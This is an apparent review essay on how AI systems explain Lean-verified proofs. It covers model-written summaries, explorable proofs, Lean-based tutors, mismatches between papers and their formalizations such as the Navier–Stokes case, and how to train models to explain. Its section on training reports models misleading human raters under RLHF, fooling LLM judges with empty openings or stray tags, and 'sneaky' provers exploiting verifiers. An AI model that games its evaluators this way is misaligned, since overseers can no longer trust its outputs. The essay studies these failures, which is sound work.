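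For the first task, the researchers measured how far the chosen steps were from the conclusion, on a scale from 0 (the conclusion itself) to 1 (the most distant step). Two graduate students, who did the same tasks for comparison, averaged about 0.4 and chose steps throughout the proofs. Most of the nine models were strongly biased toward steps near the conclusion.

Two students are a small sample, and choosing distant steps doesn't in itself make a summary better. But the models' habit of favouring the last few steps would be a serious handicap in mathematics. Mathlib's proof of Euclid's theorem introduces the number n! + 1 at the start, and the last steps before the contradiction are that p divides n! and that p divides 1. A summary that favoured those last steps would leave out the proof's main idea, which is to use n! + 1.

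Five people rated the summaries and messages written by four models and the students. Some of their average ratings are below (higher is better).

| Writer | Summary: coverage | Summary: faithfulness | Message: suits the reader | Message: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.65 | 3.76 | 3.54 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.62 | 4.44 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 4.63 | 3.86 | 3.85 | 4.11 |
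| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.60 | 4.00 | 3.89 | 4.24 |
| Graduate students | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.59 | 4.96 |

The summaries by Mistral and GPT-4.1 mini covered nearly as much as the students' summaries, but the raters found the models' summaries clearly less faithful, even though the models were given the whole proof. All four models are weak by current standards, so the gap has probably narrowed since.

In a 2026 extension, Jobanputra and colleagues tested whether the models needed the proof. Mistral and GPT-4.1 mini wrote some messages from the full proof and others from only a justification. A justification is a minimal set of stored facts and rules that implies the conclusion, with no intermediate steps. Seven experts judged which message was better.

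| Subject | Full proof better | Justification better | Tie or no majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell lines | 17.5% | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Recipes | 20.0% | 17.5% | 62.5% |
| Drones | 82.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |

The full proof helped greatly with drones because its intermediate steps turned raw data into something a pilot could use. One message written with the proof warned of a possible crash into a rock ahead, while the message written without it gave the rock's coordinates and mentioned high speed. With cell lines, the intermediate steps made the messages worse. One message written from a justification named glioblastoma, the cancer that the cells model, while the message written from the proof used only the vague phrase "cancer models". The researchers suggest that this may result from the preference for late steps, where the proof has already replaced the specific cancer with a general category.

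A complete proof isn't always the best starting point for an explanation. The closest thing to a justification in mathematics is a list of the theorems a proof cites, and a specialist may sometimes learn more from that list than from a summary of every step.

### Letting readers try examples

Readers can rate a text highly without learning from it. Students liked an earlier system of annotated video proofs, but their measured comprehension didn't improve. Kambhamettu and colleagues therefore tested what readers of their explorable proofs could do afterwards.

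The system starts from a written proof. Claude Code writes a Lean version that follows it step by step, with a named `have` line for each claim, and another model links the written proof's sentences to the Lean lines. A reader can then choose a number and see what each step becomes for that number, with values that Lean computed. She can also choose a number that violates the theorem's assumptions and see which step fails, or click on a claim to see which earlier steps it depends on.

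Sixteen computer science undergraduates studied one pair of theorems with explorable proofs and another pair with an ordinary written proof and the chatbot Gemini. They had 15 minutes for each pair and later answered questions from memory. An instructor compared the students' descriptions of the proofs without knowing which tool they had used, and preferred those from explorable proofs in 77.5% of comparisons for one pair of theorems and 90% for the other. On the remaining questions, students averaged 2.59 out of 3 for correctness with explorable proofs and 1.67 with the chatbot. They were no better with explorable proofs at putting the scrambled steps of a proof in order. Thirteen of the 16 students preferred explorable proofs.

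One question came close to testing insight. Students had to say how to generalize the theorem that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square. The proof multiplies the outer factors to get p = n(n + 3) and the inner factors to get (n + 1)(n + 2) = p + 2, so the whole expression is p(p + 2) + 1 = (p + 1)². A student with a typical score after using explorable proofs correctly answered that the spacing between the factors could change as long as the added constant changed too. With a spacing of 2, for instance, 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 16 = 121 = 11². A typical answer from the chatbot condition kept the + 1, which fails here because 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 1 = 106 isn't a square.

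The system did not have to state this insight in text. Students may have reached it by trying numbers, since they looked at an average of 10.8 examples each with explorable proofs but asked Gemini only 2.8 questions. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that the speed of trying examples may explain the benefit better than the formal proof does, though they think the formal proof makes that speed possible.

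The study is good evidence that a Lean proof can help a student understand a written one, but weaker evidence that a model can explain a Lean proof, because the written proof came first. The students read only four proofs, all short and algebraic, and the researchers had to revise their prompts several times to prepare some of them. With a research theorem, a reader may not have any numbers to try.

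### Tutors that put Lean's verdict into words

A tutor has to explain Lean's response to a proof that may be wrong or unfinished. *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tutor for basic facts about whole numbers, such as a + b = b + a, which students prove by induction. A model formalizes the student's proof one step at a time until Lean reports an error. The system then searches for a tactic that would lead to a complete proof, and a model turns the error and the tactic into feedback.

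Two graduate students with teaching experience used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate feedback that GPT-4o mini wrote, with and without access to Lean, on 21 incorrect proofs. Access to Lean raised the average accuracy of hints from 3.1 to 3.7 and of suggested next steps from 2.8 to 3.7. Explanations of what the student had done wrong averaged 3.4 for accuracy either way.

These numbers overstate how well the system works, because the test included only proofs that it had formalized successfully, and it had formalized only 30% of the incorrect ones. The researchers had also made the incorrect proofs by deleting steps from correct ones. When GPT-4 rated the same feedback, it scored the version without Lean higher on almost every measure, which is another reason to be wary of readability scores from a language model.

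LeanTutor's explanations mostly restate a single tactic. This works for exercises where one tactic corresponds to one sentence of prose, but that correspondence soon fails. *Formally Verified AI Co-Reasoning*, a 2026 follow-up by Mehta, Lu and colleagues, formalized 100 homework proofs from a linear algebra course and checked how much of the Lean text matched something the student had written. About 79% of the lemmas matched, but only 41% of the smaller claims inside them and 10% of the states between tactics. A language model judged the matches, so the figures are approximate. Still, about nine-tenths of a restatement that described every one of those states would be material the student had seen no need to write.

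LeanTutor's successor, *LeanSide*, had this problem with real students. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) gave its informalizer only the Lean code and Lean's error messages, not the student's own proof, to find out how much the information from Lean could help without a model's teaching skill. Twenty-three students from a linear algebra course submitted 137 proofs, and the system gave three main kinds of feedback. Experts judged whether each message was understandable.

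| Feedback | Understandable |
|---|---|
| What is wrong with a step | 61 of 97 (63%) |
| Why a proof with only correct steps is still incomplete | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| What to prove next | 11 of 13 (85%) |

The same informalizer wrote all three, so the difference must come mainly from the Lean text it was given. The hints about what to prove next came from lemmas the researchers had prepared to match the course's marking scheme. The other messages came from whatever low-level goal Lean had failed to prove. One stuck student received a message about a conjugate transpose, an operation on complex matrices, although the course used only real ones. When he ran the same unfinished proof again, he got a useful hint.

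This suggests that even a simple informalizer can explain machine proofs well if the lemmas are the right size. But people had to check the lemmas for every problem, and they knew the solutions in advance from a marking scheme, which wouldn't exist for a new theorem.

Students made progress in 52 of the 87 revisions that followed feedback. In 16 others, they struggled with a message that was accurate but hard to understand, and in 7 they had no overall strategy, which the system couldn't supply. Lean can confirm that a step is correct, but it can't check whether the step brings the student closer to a proof. For one of the confusing messages, the researchers gave ChatGPT the problem and the student's answer, and it identified the mistake at a higher level. An ordinary chatbot may therefore explain better than LeanSide did, but Lean wouldn't check whether its explanation is right.

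The students could also open the Lean code, but 20 of the 23 found nothing they needed in it. The other three found its comments helpful. One of these students had written a step that the system marked as correct, and learned from a comment that Lean had accepted it only because both sides were 0, not for the reason the student had in mind.

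## How can a reader tell whether an explanation matches the checked proof?

Lean's kernel checks the formal proof, but nothing checks the prose beside it, so the prose could be fluent and wrong even when Lean accepts the proof. A reader can then learn a true theorem but get a mistaken idea of why it holds, like the LeanSide student who had the wrong reason for a correct step.

### Three kinds of mismatch

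Sometimes the formal statement isn't the one people intended. Lecture notes from a short course in Hanoi (VIASM, 2026) give an example. The intended claim is that every prime above 2 is odd, but the Lean theorem assumes both that p is prime and that p = 4. No number satisfies both assumptions, so the proof is trivial, and an explanation that stated the intended claim would not match it. Ordinary notation makes such mistakes easy. *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (Ma, 2026) lists six formal readings of a single integral sign, and an explanation that mentions only "the integral" could mean any of them.

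The prose can also contain an error that the formal proof doesn't. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The wrong proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. The model returned a correct Lean proof that used the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A reader who took Lean's acceptance as a check on the prose would believe the wrong factorization.

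Finally, the prose can be sound but describe a different argument. Another of their examples concerns a symmetric matrix A, a square grid of numbers in which the entry aᵢⱼ equals aⱼᵢ. The theorem is that the diagonal entries of A² never add up to a negative number. The prose proof first changes coordinates so that all entries off the diagonal are 0, and then gets a sum of squares. GPT-6 Astra Ultra's Lean proof does not change coordinates. The diagonal sum equals the sum of all the products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ, and each product is already a square because A is symmetric.

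Bastounis and colleagues call the second proof completely different, which seems a little strong, since it is roughly the first proof without an unnecessary step. But a reader of the prose would wrongly think that the theorem depends on being able to make A diagonal.

It isn't clear how closely an explanation should match the checked proof. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article whose proofs strictly follow the rules of formal logic, so one prose proof can correspond to many formal ones. A reasonable standard, suggested by Hamami and Morris's trees, is that a restatement should match the individual steps of the checked proof, while a plan only has to match the upper branches of its tree.

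### The Navier–Stokes comparison

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, which settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published a long paper and a Lean proof. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents reached their solution after about 88 hours and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it. Bastounis and colleagues asked whether the Lean proof follows the paper, which a reader needs to know when using the paper as an explanation of the Lean proof.

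They compared two estimates in the paper with the closest Lean theorems they could find. The first estimate is for solutions φ of the equation Nφ = F, where Nφ is the rate of change of φ in a fixed direction and F is a smooth function on a two-dimensional torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined). The paper bounds the derivatives of φ up to order m using the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The Lean theorem uses the derivatives of F up to order m + 5, so its estimate is weaker.

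The two proofs show why. Both split F into waves, each with a frequency k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency k has size at most about (1 + |k|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. Solving the equation can multiply this by about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to about (1 + |k|)ᵐ. That leaves (1 + |k|)⁻³. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof applies a general lemma that leaves (1 + |k|)⁻⁴ instead, which requires F to have one more bounded derivative.

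The paper's estimate appears to be right, and the Lean version just uses one more derivative than it needs. With only three extra derivatives, the total would behave like the sum of 1/r, which is infinite, so four is the fewest that works in this calculation. The unneeded derivative also appears in several related Lean theorems, but the plan is the same in both versions.

The second mismatch is more serious. To show that two solutions with velocities u and v are the same, the paper bounds the effect of their difference in pressure near the edge of a large ball of radius R. The paper's bound depends only on B, which measures the size of v − u. The Lean bound also depends on A, which measures how quickly v − u varies from place to place. Bastounis and colleagues say that the two bounds are not easy to compare.

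The arguments differ here too. Both use the Riesz transforms, which recover the pressure from the velocity. The paper cites a known theorem that these transforms are bounded in the L³ᐟ² norm, a measure of a function's size. The Lean proof needs this only for the L² norm, where it is much easier to prove, and reaches that norm by introducing a derivative, which is where A comes from. The reason may be that this avoids formalizing the cited theorem. An explanation based on the paper would wrongly include the L³ᐟ² theorem among the results the checked proof uses.

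### The prose and the theorem

Neither mismatch casts doubt on the theorem. A Lean proof can reach its conclusion through weaker estimates or a different argument, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They argue that Lean's acceptance doesn't show the paper to be right, though they don't claim it is wrong. Referees, in their view, should therefore read the paper as they would any other.

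That is correct, but their abstract goes further in suggesting that the process "may offer no confidence" in the original argument. The Lean version of the first estimate follows nearly the same calculation as the paper, which is surely some evidence for the paper's version. For the pressure estimate, the Lean proof gives almost no support to the paper's argument, so someone has to check that argument separately. Two examples are too few to show how common either kind of mismatch is in a paper of well over 100 pages.

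Public discussion has tended to treat these questions as one. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, which is reasonable. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* described the Lean files as a formalization of the argument, the claim that the comparison undermines. Reed (2026), in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift*, instead concludes that people must read a machine-written formal proof line by line before trusting the result. The changed bound is no reason to do that, because the kernel has already checked those lines.

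OpenAI's own description is more careful. On the page for its code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI writes that the code contains formalizations of the "results presented in" the papers. This is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but not if it means every numbered estimate.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied to the criticism. When Reed wrote on 8 October, it was unclear whether the company would revise the Lean code or defend it. Lean's users don't seem to have published a detailed reply either. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch cites the paper in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026), where he discusses the risk that Lean has verified a different theorem from the intended one. He thinks Lean has a good track record but is now in "uncharted territory". He expects people to read the proofs and fix them where necessary, which will take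 time.

A separate dispute concerns the theorem itself. In OpenAI's theorems, breakdown happens for some smooth starting flow and some smooth external force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. Comparing the paper's estimates with the Lean code can't resolve this dispute, because it is about which statement mathematicians wanted proved.

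### Can any system guarantee a match?

Bastounis and colleagues also claim that no current AI system can guarantee a faithful translation from prose into Lean, and that building one that can is a major open problem. Part of their argument is theoretical. A textbook might define n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation, p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0, has no solution in natural numbers. It might then set r = 1/(n + 1) and state that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if there is such an n. No program can determine this for every polynomial, not even one that could solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops.

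Lean may not reveal the problem. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so no suitable n exists. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

This rules out a translator that handles every possible text correctly, but human translators don't meet that standard either. A sensible translator could decline to translate the passage or add the assumption that n exists. The ambiguity also arises because the original text is in prose, whereas an explanation of a formal proof starts from Lean, where every definition is precise. The example is still a useful warning, because a model might describe n as "the smallest such number" and leave out what Lean does when there isn't one.

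Their practical evidence seems more worrying. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 declarations. Meta reported in its paper that 56% of the statements in one book had been formalized. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, couldn't find any formalized statement in that book without a fatal error. Another user, Brian Nugent, examined the algebraic geometry code and found that the successful parts were exactly the ones already in Mathlib. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI systems.

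### An explanation that survives a casual reading

An invented example shows how a reader can miss a mismatch. The theorem is that the product of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 6.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem six_dvd (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have h : n % 6 = 0 ∨ n % 6 = 1 ∨ n % 6 = 2 ∨
      n % 6 = 3 ∨ n % 6 = 4 ∨ n % 6 = 5 := by omega
  apply Nat.dvd_of_mod_eq_zero
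  rcases h with h | h | h | h | h | h <;>
    simp [Nat.mul_mod, Nat.add_mod, h]
```

Suppose a model explains it like this:

*Among any three consecutive numbers, one is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, the product is a multiple of 6. The Lean proof confirms this by considering the possible remainders of n.*

The mathematics in the explanation is correct, and its last sentence refers to something that is in the file, where `n % 6` means the remainder when n is divided by 6. But the proof in the file works by replacing n with each of the remainders 0 to 5 and calculating the product. For remainders 1, 2 and 3 the products are 6, 24 and 60, and in the other three cases one of the factors is a multiple of 6. The proof doesn't use the argument about even numbers and multiples of 3 in the explanation's first two sentences.

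The difference matters to anyone who wants to adapt the proof. To show that n(n + 1)(2n + 1) is also a multiple of 6, one only has to replace the expression in the checked argument. The explanation's argument doesn't apply as it stands, because 2n + 1 usually isn't the number after n + 1. But the explanation suggests that the product of any p consecutive numbers is a multiple of p, which nobody could prove for all p by listing remainders.

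### Formalizing the explanation

One check is to translate the explanation back into Lean and compare the result with the checked proof. This has only recently become practical, because writing formal proofs used to be "excruciatingly tedious" (*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, 2026).

The translator may correct errors in the explanation as it translates, as GPT-6 Astra Ultra did with the wrong factorization. Its instructions were to produce something Lean would accept, and Lean doesn't check whether the translation matches the prose. A stricter method would turn each claim in the explanation into its own Lean statement and forbid the model to change the claim. Lean could not then accept the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². This could catch many errors in the prose, but it wouldn't flag the explanation of the multiple of 6, because each mathematical claim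 in that explanation is true.

Comparing the two formal versions is also difficult. *ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) compares formal statements by testing whether each implies the other. On 244 competition problems, its system improved on an existing prover by 31.14% by this measure but by only 1.64% in how often Lean accepted the output, so acceptance was a poor guide to whether the statement was right.

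Even this test can mislead. Bastounis and colleagues mention that a careless translator might confuse "there are infinitely many odd numbers" with "there are infinitely many primes." Both are true, so a capable prover can show they are equivalent by proving each from scratch. The test is informative only if the proof of equivalence is required to be too simple to contain a proof of the theorem. There is no such test for comparing arguments, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable.

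### Linking claims to lemmas

A more informative check is to link each claim in the prose to a named lemma in the Lean file, much as explorable proofs link sentences to lines. The missing derivative in the Navier–Stokes proof was found this way, when someone compared the paper's estimate with its nearest Lean equivalent. In the example about multiples of 6, the claim that one number is a multiple of 3 would have no lemma to link to, which would reveal the mismatch.

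But a link doesn't show that the proof uses the lemma. Bastounis and colleagues found another pressure estimate in OpenAI's code that the proof of the main theorem apparently doesn't use. A model could likewise add a lemma about multiples of 3 to the short file above, prove it, link to it and leave the rest unchanged. Software can detect this by tracing which lemmas the final theorem depends on. A reader could also delete a lemma described as essential in the explanation and see whether Lean still accepts the proof. If it does, the explanation is wrong about that lemma, but even a lemma that the proof needs may be a minor technicality.

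Links also become less useful at higher levels of explanation. Software can help check a claim like "this estimate is Lemma 12", but a claim like "we need this estimate because the obvious approach fails" usually has no corresponding line in the proof file.

### Asking a second model

Another model can compare the explanation with the checked proof. GPT-6 Astra Ultra identified each of the Navier–Stokes mismatches in a little over three minutes and located the relevant Lean code. It is closely related to the model that OpenAI used to write the formalization, so models of this kind can apparently detect mismatches that they also introduce.

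This was a favourable test, because the prompts named the estimate and said that the researchers were concerned about its translation. It doesn't show how many mismatches the model would find unprompted, or how often it would report one that wasn't there. Using models from different companies might help. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, count a translated statement as faithful only if Lean accepts it and two models from different families approve it. But the models judge only statements, which are much shorter than arguments. Idrissi's worry that different models share blind spots applies here too, and the textbook project showed that AI reviewers can approve a great deal of bad work.

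### Questioning the reader

One could instead test the reader by asking her questions about the proof or having her adapt it. This is a good test of whether she has learned something, but a poor test of whether she has learned the checked argument. A student who had read the explanation about multiples of 6 could answer questions about it well and easily extend it to five consecutive numbers, which would be evidence of insight, but not of insight into the Lean proof.

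Questions about the file itself would work better. A tester could ask her what happens in the Lean proof when n leaves remainder 4 when divided by 6. The explanation would lead her to look for a multiple of 3 and an even number, but in the file, n + 2 leaves remainder 0, so the product does too. However, writing such questions and marking the answers requires someone who knows the checked proof, and there may be no such person for a very long machine-written proof.

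### When a different argument is worth having

The explanation of the multiple of 6 doesn't describe the checked proof, but it is arguably better than that proof. It gives a reason for the result, leads to a more general theorem, and is itself a proof. The same is true of the even-and-odd trick in the AIME problem and of the Gaussian integers. A reader who wants to understand a theorem rather than a particular file may have no reason to object to unfaithful explanations like these.

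If an explanation doesn't match the checked proof, the reader loses Lean's guarantee. This hardly matters for a three-sentence argument, which she can check herself, but it matters a lot for a hundred pages of analysis, because the explanation is then an ordinary unchecked proof. Even a harmless mismatch can cause trouble when people build on the explanation. Someone who cites the four-derivative estimate from the Navier–Stokes paper is relying on the paper's proof, although she might reasonably think that Lean had verified the estimate.

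A wrong explanation could mislead mathematicians even if the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues imagine mathematicians accepting a faulty prose proof of the Riemann hypothesis because Lean had verified a different, correct proof. The hypothesis would still be true, but people would try to use the faulty ideas on other problems and might take years to find out why they didn't work.

A model that gives a different argument from the one in the checked proof should say so. If the argument matters, someone can formalize it as a second proof, with a lemma for each main claim, and check that the final theorem depends on those lemmas.

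## Can explaining be trained the way proving was?

Linking claims to lemmas can expose a bad explanation, but it doesn't score explanations as easily and exactly as Lean scores proofs. Models learn from scores, so this difference could be much of the reason they prove better than they explain.

### Why proving improved so fast

Reinforcement learning can reward a model when Lean accepts its proof. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) describes a common method in which the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward for that problem's attempts, divided by their standard deviation. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores about +2.6 and each failure scores about −0.4, so training makes the successful proof more likely.

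If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the problem. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes using Lean to give an additional reward for each tactic, counting everything from the first error onwards as wrong. The model can then still learn which opening steps of a failed proof were sound.

Nobody has to read the model's attempts at a formal proof, and persuasive wording can't make the kernel accept a wrong step. Lean can also help train models to check prose proofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a prose proof with a formal step, has Lean check the formal one, and uses the results to train a model that finds errors in prose without Lean. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) also trains a model to find errors in prose proofs, and adds a check on whether those errors are real.

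Developers can therefore reward correct prose, though less precisely than they can reward correct Lean. But an accurate prose restatement of the Lean proof of Euclid's theorem would get full marks even though it gives n! + 1 no more emphasis than the routine steps.

### What it would take to score an explanation

An explanation works if a reader understands the proof afterwards, so a direct test of it needs a reader. In Kambhamettu and colleagues' study of explorable proofs, students had 15 minutes for each pair of theorems, and people then marked their answers. Cetin and colleagues, who trained a model to explain solutions to other models, used 125 training steps with 1,024 explanations each, or 128,000 in total. At 15 minutes per explanation, human readers would need 32,000 hours, about 16 years of full-time work for one person.

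One person couldn't judge several explanations of the same theorem, because someone who has just understood it can't tell whether the next explanation would have worked on its own. Cetin and colleagues compared 64 explanations of each problem. Doing that with people would require 64 fresh readers with similar backgrounds.

Readers also want different things. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, point out that a short solution may be ideal for an expert but unhelpful to a student learning a new concept. An average of their preferences could favour an explanation that suits neither. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) argues that explaining a proof well requires a deep understanding of its context and audience, and that this will probably be much harder for AI than formalization.

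### Ratings, judges and length

Developers can ask people to rate explanations instead of testing what people learned from them. This is faster, but it rewards whatever people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training for human approval taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. Rewarding only correct answers had fewer side effects, but on reading questions it left the explanations generally unconvincing, because the reward did nothing to improve them.

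Ratings could also favour too much polish, because readers might prefer a smoother proof but learn less from it. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, calls exposition a "fuzzier" target than verification and warns that a proof can be "too slickly written", so that hard steps look as easy as routine ones. Human authors often show readers where to slow down by leaving signs of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma.

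A language model can rate explanations far more cheaply than people can. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a small model that learned to write prose proofs by having another model mark them against a rubric. But a model in training can learn to exploit flaws in its judge. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), one model stopped reasoning and wrote only openings such as "Solution", which the judge rewarded. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), another earned high marks with stray brackets and HTML tags.

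Both judges made mistakes even though they had a correct answer to compare with, which a judge of clarity would not have. Better judges and limits on how far training can change a model both help, but a fluent explanation that says slightly too little is also harder to notice than obvious nonsense.

Length is harder to fake, and ProofOptimizer shows that a model can learn to shorten Lean proofs. But no kernel checks whether a shortened prose proof leaves out something essential. Petrov and colleagues asked 11 models for briefer solutions to competition problems. A mild request lowered the median model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points and a strong one by 10.9, because models skipped important steps or asserted them without proof. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) warns that rewarding correctness alone may have the opposite effect and teach models to write safe, verbose proofs.

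A measure of structure might be a better training target. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares formal proofs with versions that don't use lemmas, to see how much of the possible saving in space each proof achieves. The figure is 31% for AI-written proofs and 73% for Mathlib. Rewarding a higher figure would encourage models to reuse lemmas, but a lemma can save a lot of space without expressing an idea.

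### A game with a small verifier

Another substitute is to test whether a weaker reader can check the argument. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, rewarding only correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, given 45 seconds per solution, could reliably judge whether solutions from before the training were correct, but they became slower and less accurate as training went on.

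The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The researchers instruct the prover to be either helpful or sneaky, and reward it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when helpful and incorrect ones when sneaky. After each round, they train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the latest solutions, so earlier tricks should stop working.

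Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors checked its solutions faster and made fewer mistakes. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those from before training, and far more of them were correct. But its accuracy was about 60%, compared with about 80% for the prover trained for correctness alone. The researchers call this gap the "legibility tax".

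The verifier's size mattered. Training went similarly for verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. A very weak verifier may be unable to follow any solution, and a very strong one may not need clear writing, though the researchers couldn't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause.

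They also tried rewarding the prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct. The prover learned to exploit the verifier until fewer than 20% of its answers were right. Retraining made the verifier harder to fool, but a pilot study with design flaws found no significant improvement in how well people could judge the solutions.

The main result is good evidence that the reward affects how readable a model's solutions are. It is weaker evidence about explanation, because the contractors only had to spot errors, not understand why a method works. The problems were also easy, and the reward for correctness did not depend on the reasoning, whereas Lean checks every step of a proof.

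### Translators and students

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee tested this on similar problems with small, old models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). Their solver was right 57.0% of the time, and a translator trained through a similar game to make the solver's solutions checkable was right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained to do both was right only 22.3% of the time.

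So the tax may come from making one text serve two purposes. But Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to read. They also count a translation as faithful if it has the same final answer. That check would be useless for proofs, because every proof of a theorem ends with the same theorem, so a translator of Lean proofs could substitute a different argument and still pass.

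Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured whether a larger model's reasoning helps a weaker model finish a problem. They gave small models longer and longer opening portions of the reasoning of 12 larger ones. The most accurate of the 12 ranked 11th at helping the small models reach the right answer, but the third most accurate ranked first, so a model can be both accurate and helpful. Three reward models, which developers use to score outputs during training, gave scores almost unrelated to this helpfulness.

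*Beyond Correctness* (2026) uses a similar test as a reward. The software cuts off a model's reasoning 30% to 90% of the way through and rewards the model if another model can finish the solution. An obvious way to cheat is to state the answer early.

Cetin and colleagues had to deal with this kind of cheating when they trained their "teacher" model. The teacher receives a problem with its solution and writes an explanation. Its reward is higher if the explanation raises the probability that a student model assigns to the correct solution. Repeating the solution would achieve that, so the reward also has a penalty for steps to which the student assigns low probability, given only the problem and the explanation so far.

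This penalty is close to the rationality part of Hamami and Morris's account, in which the reader has to see why someone would choose each step. An explanation of Euclid's theorem that began with n! + 1 would probably incur a large penalty. Starting with the goal of finding a number that no prime up to n divides would make n! + 1 less surprising. The teacher could also avoid the penalty by leaving out surprising ideas, but then the student might not reach the solution.

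Student models with 7 billion parameters averaged 49.5% on three maths and science tests after training on the teacher's explanations, compared with 46.6% after training on edited reasoning from much larger models. The explanations might not help people, though, since a student model may benefit from pages of detail that a person would find exhausting.

### Proofs labelled with their main techniques

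Developers can give models examples of the ideas behind proofs instead of rewarding explanations for their effect on a reader. In *Learning to Reason with Insight for Informal Theorem Proving*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that models' main difficulty is recognizing a proof's core techniques, which can be constructions, uses of known theorems, or reformulations of the problem. For Euclid's theorem, the techniques might be labeled "construct n! + 1" and "every number above 1 has a prime factor".

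If a proof needs k techniques and the model's chance of choosing each one correctly is at most δ, its chance of completing the proof is at most δᵏ. With four techniques and a 50% chance at each, the limit is about 6%. Better guesses about techniques should therefore help a lot.

The researchers started with theorems and their prose proofs. The language model DeepSeek-R1 read each proof, listed its techniques and wrote a short sketch, which produced 104,751 usable examples. The researchers then trained small models in three stages, first on the proofs alone, then on sketches followed by proofs, and finally on techniques followed by sketches and proofs. Training on the full examples from the start didn't help, perhaps because the models first had to learn to write proofs.

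In a final stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1 scored each output, weighting the quality of the techniques at 30%, logic at 30%, completeness at 25% and clarity at 15%. The table shows average scores out of 100 for proofs of competition problems.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Training on plain proofs | 23.39 | 22.64 |
| The same, with a request to plan first | 30.67 | 23.92 |
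| Three stages with labels | 27.05 | 24.74 |
| Three stages, then reinforcement learning | 35.97 | 30.87 |

The full method clearly did best, but the labels may not account for most of its advantage. For Qwen, asking for a plan helped more than training in the three labelled stages, even though those stages took three times as many passes through the data as training on plain proofs. The largest gain came from reinforcement learning that included a score for techniques, but the researchers didn't compare it with the same training without that score.

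DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the labels, provided the rewards and was one of the two judges of the results. Human reviewers of 160 proofs mostly agreed with the automatic scores, though they scored the best proofs somewhat lower.

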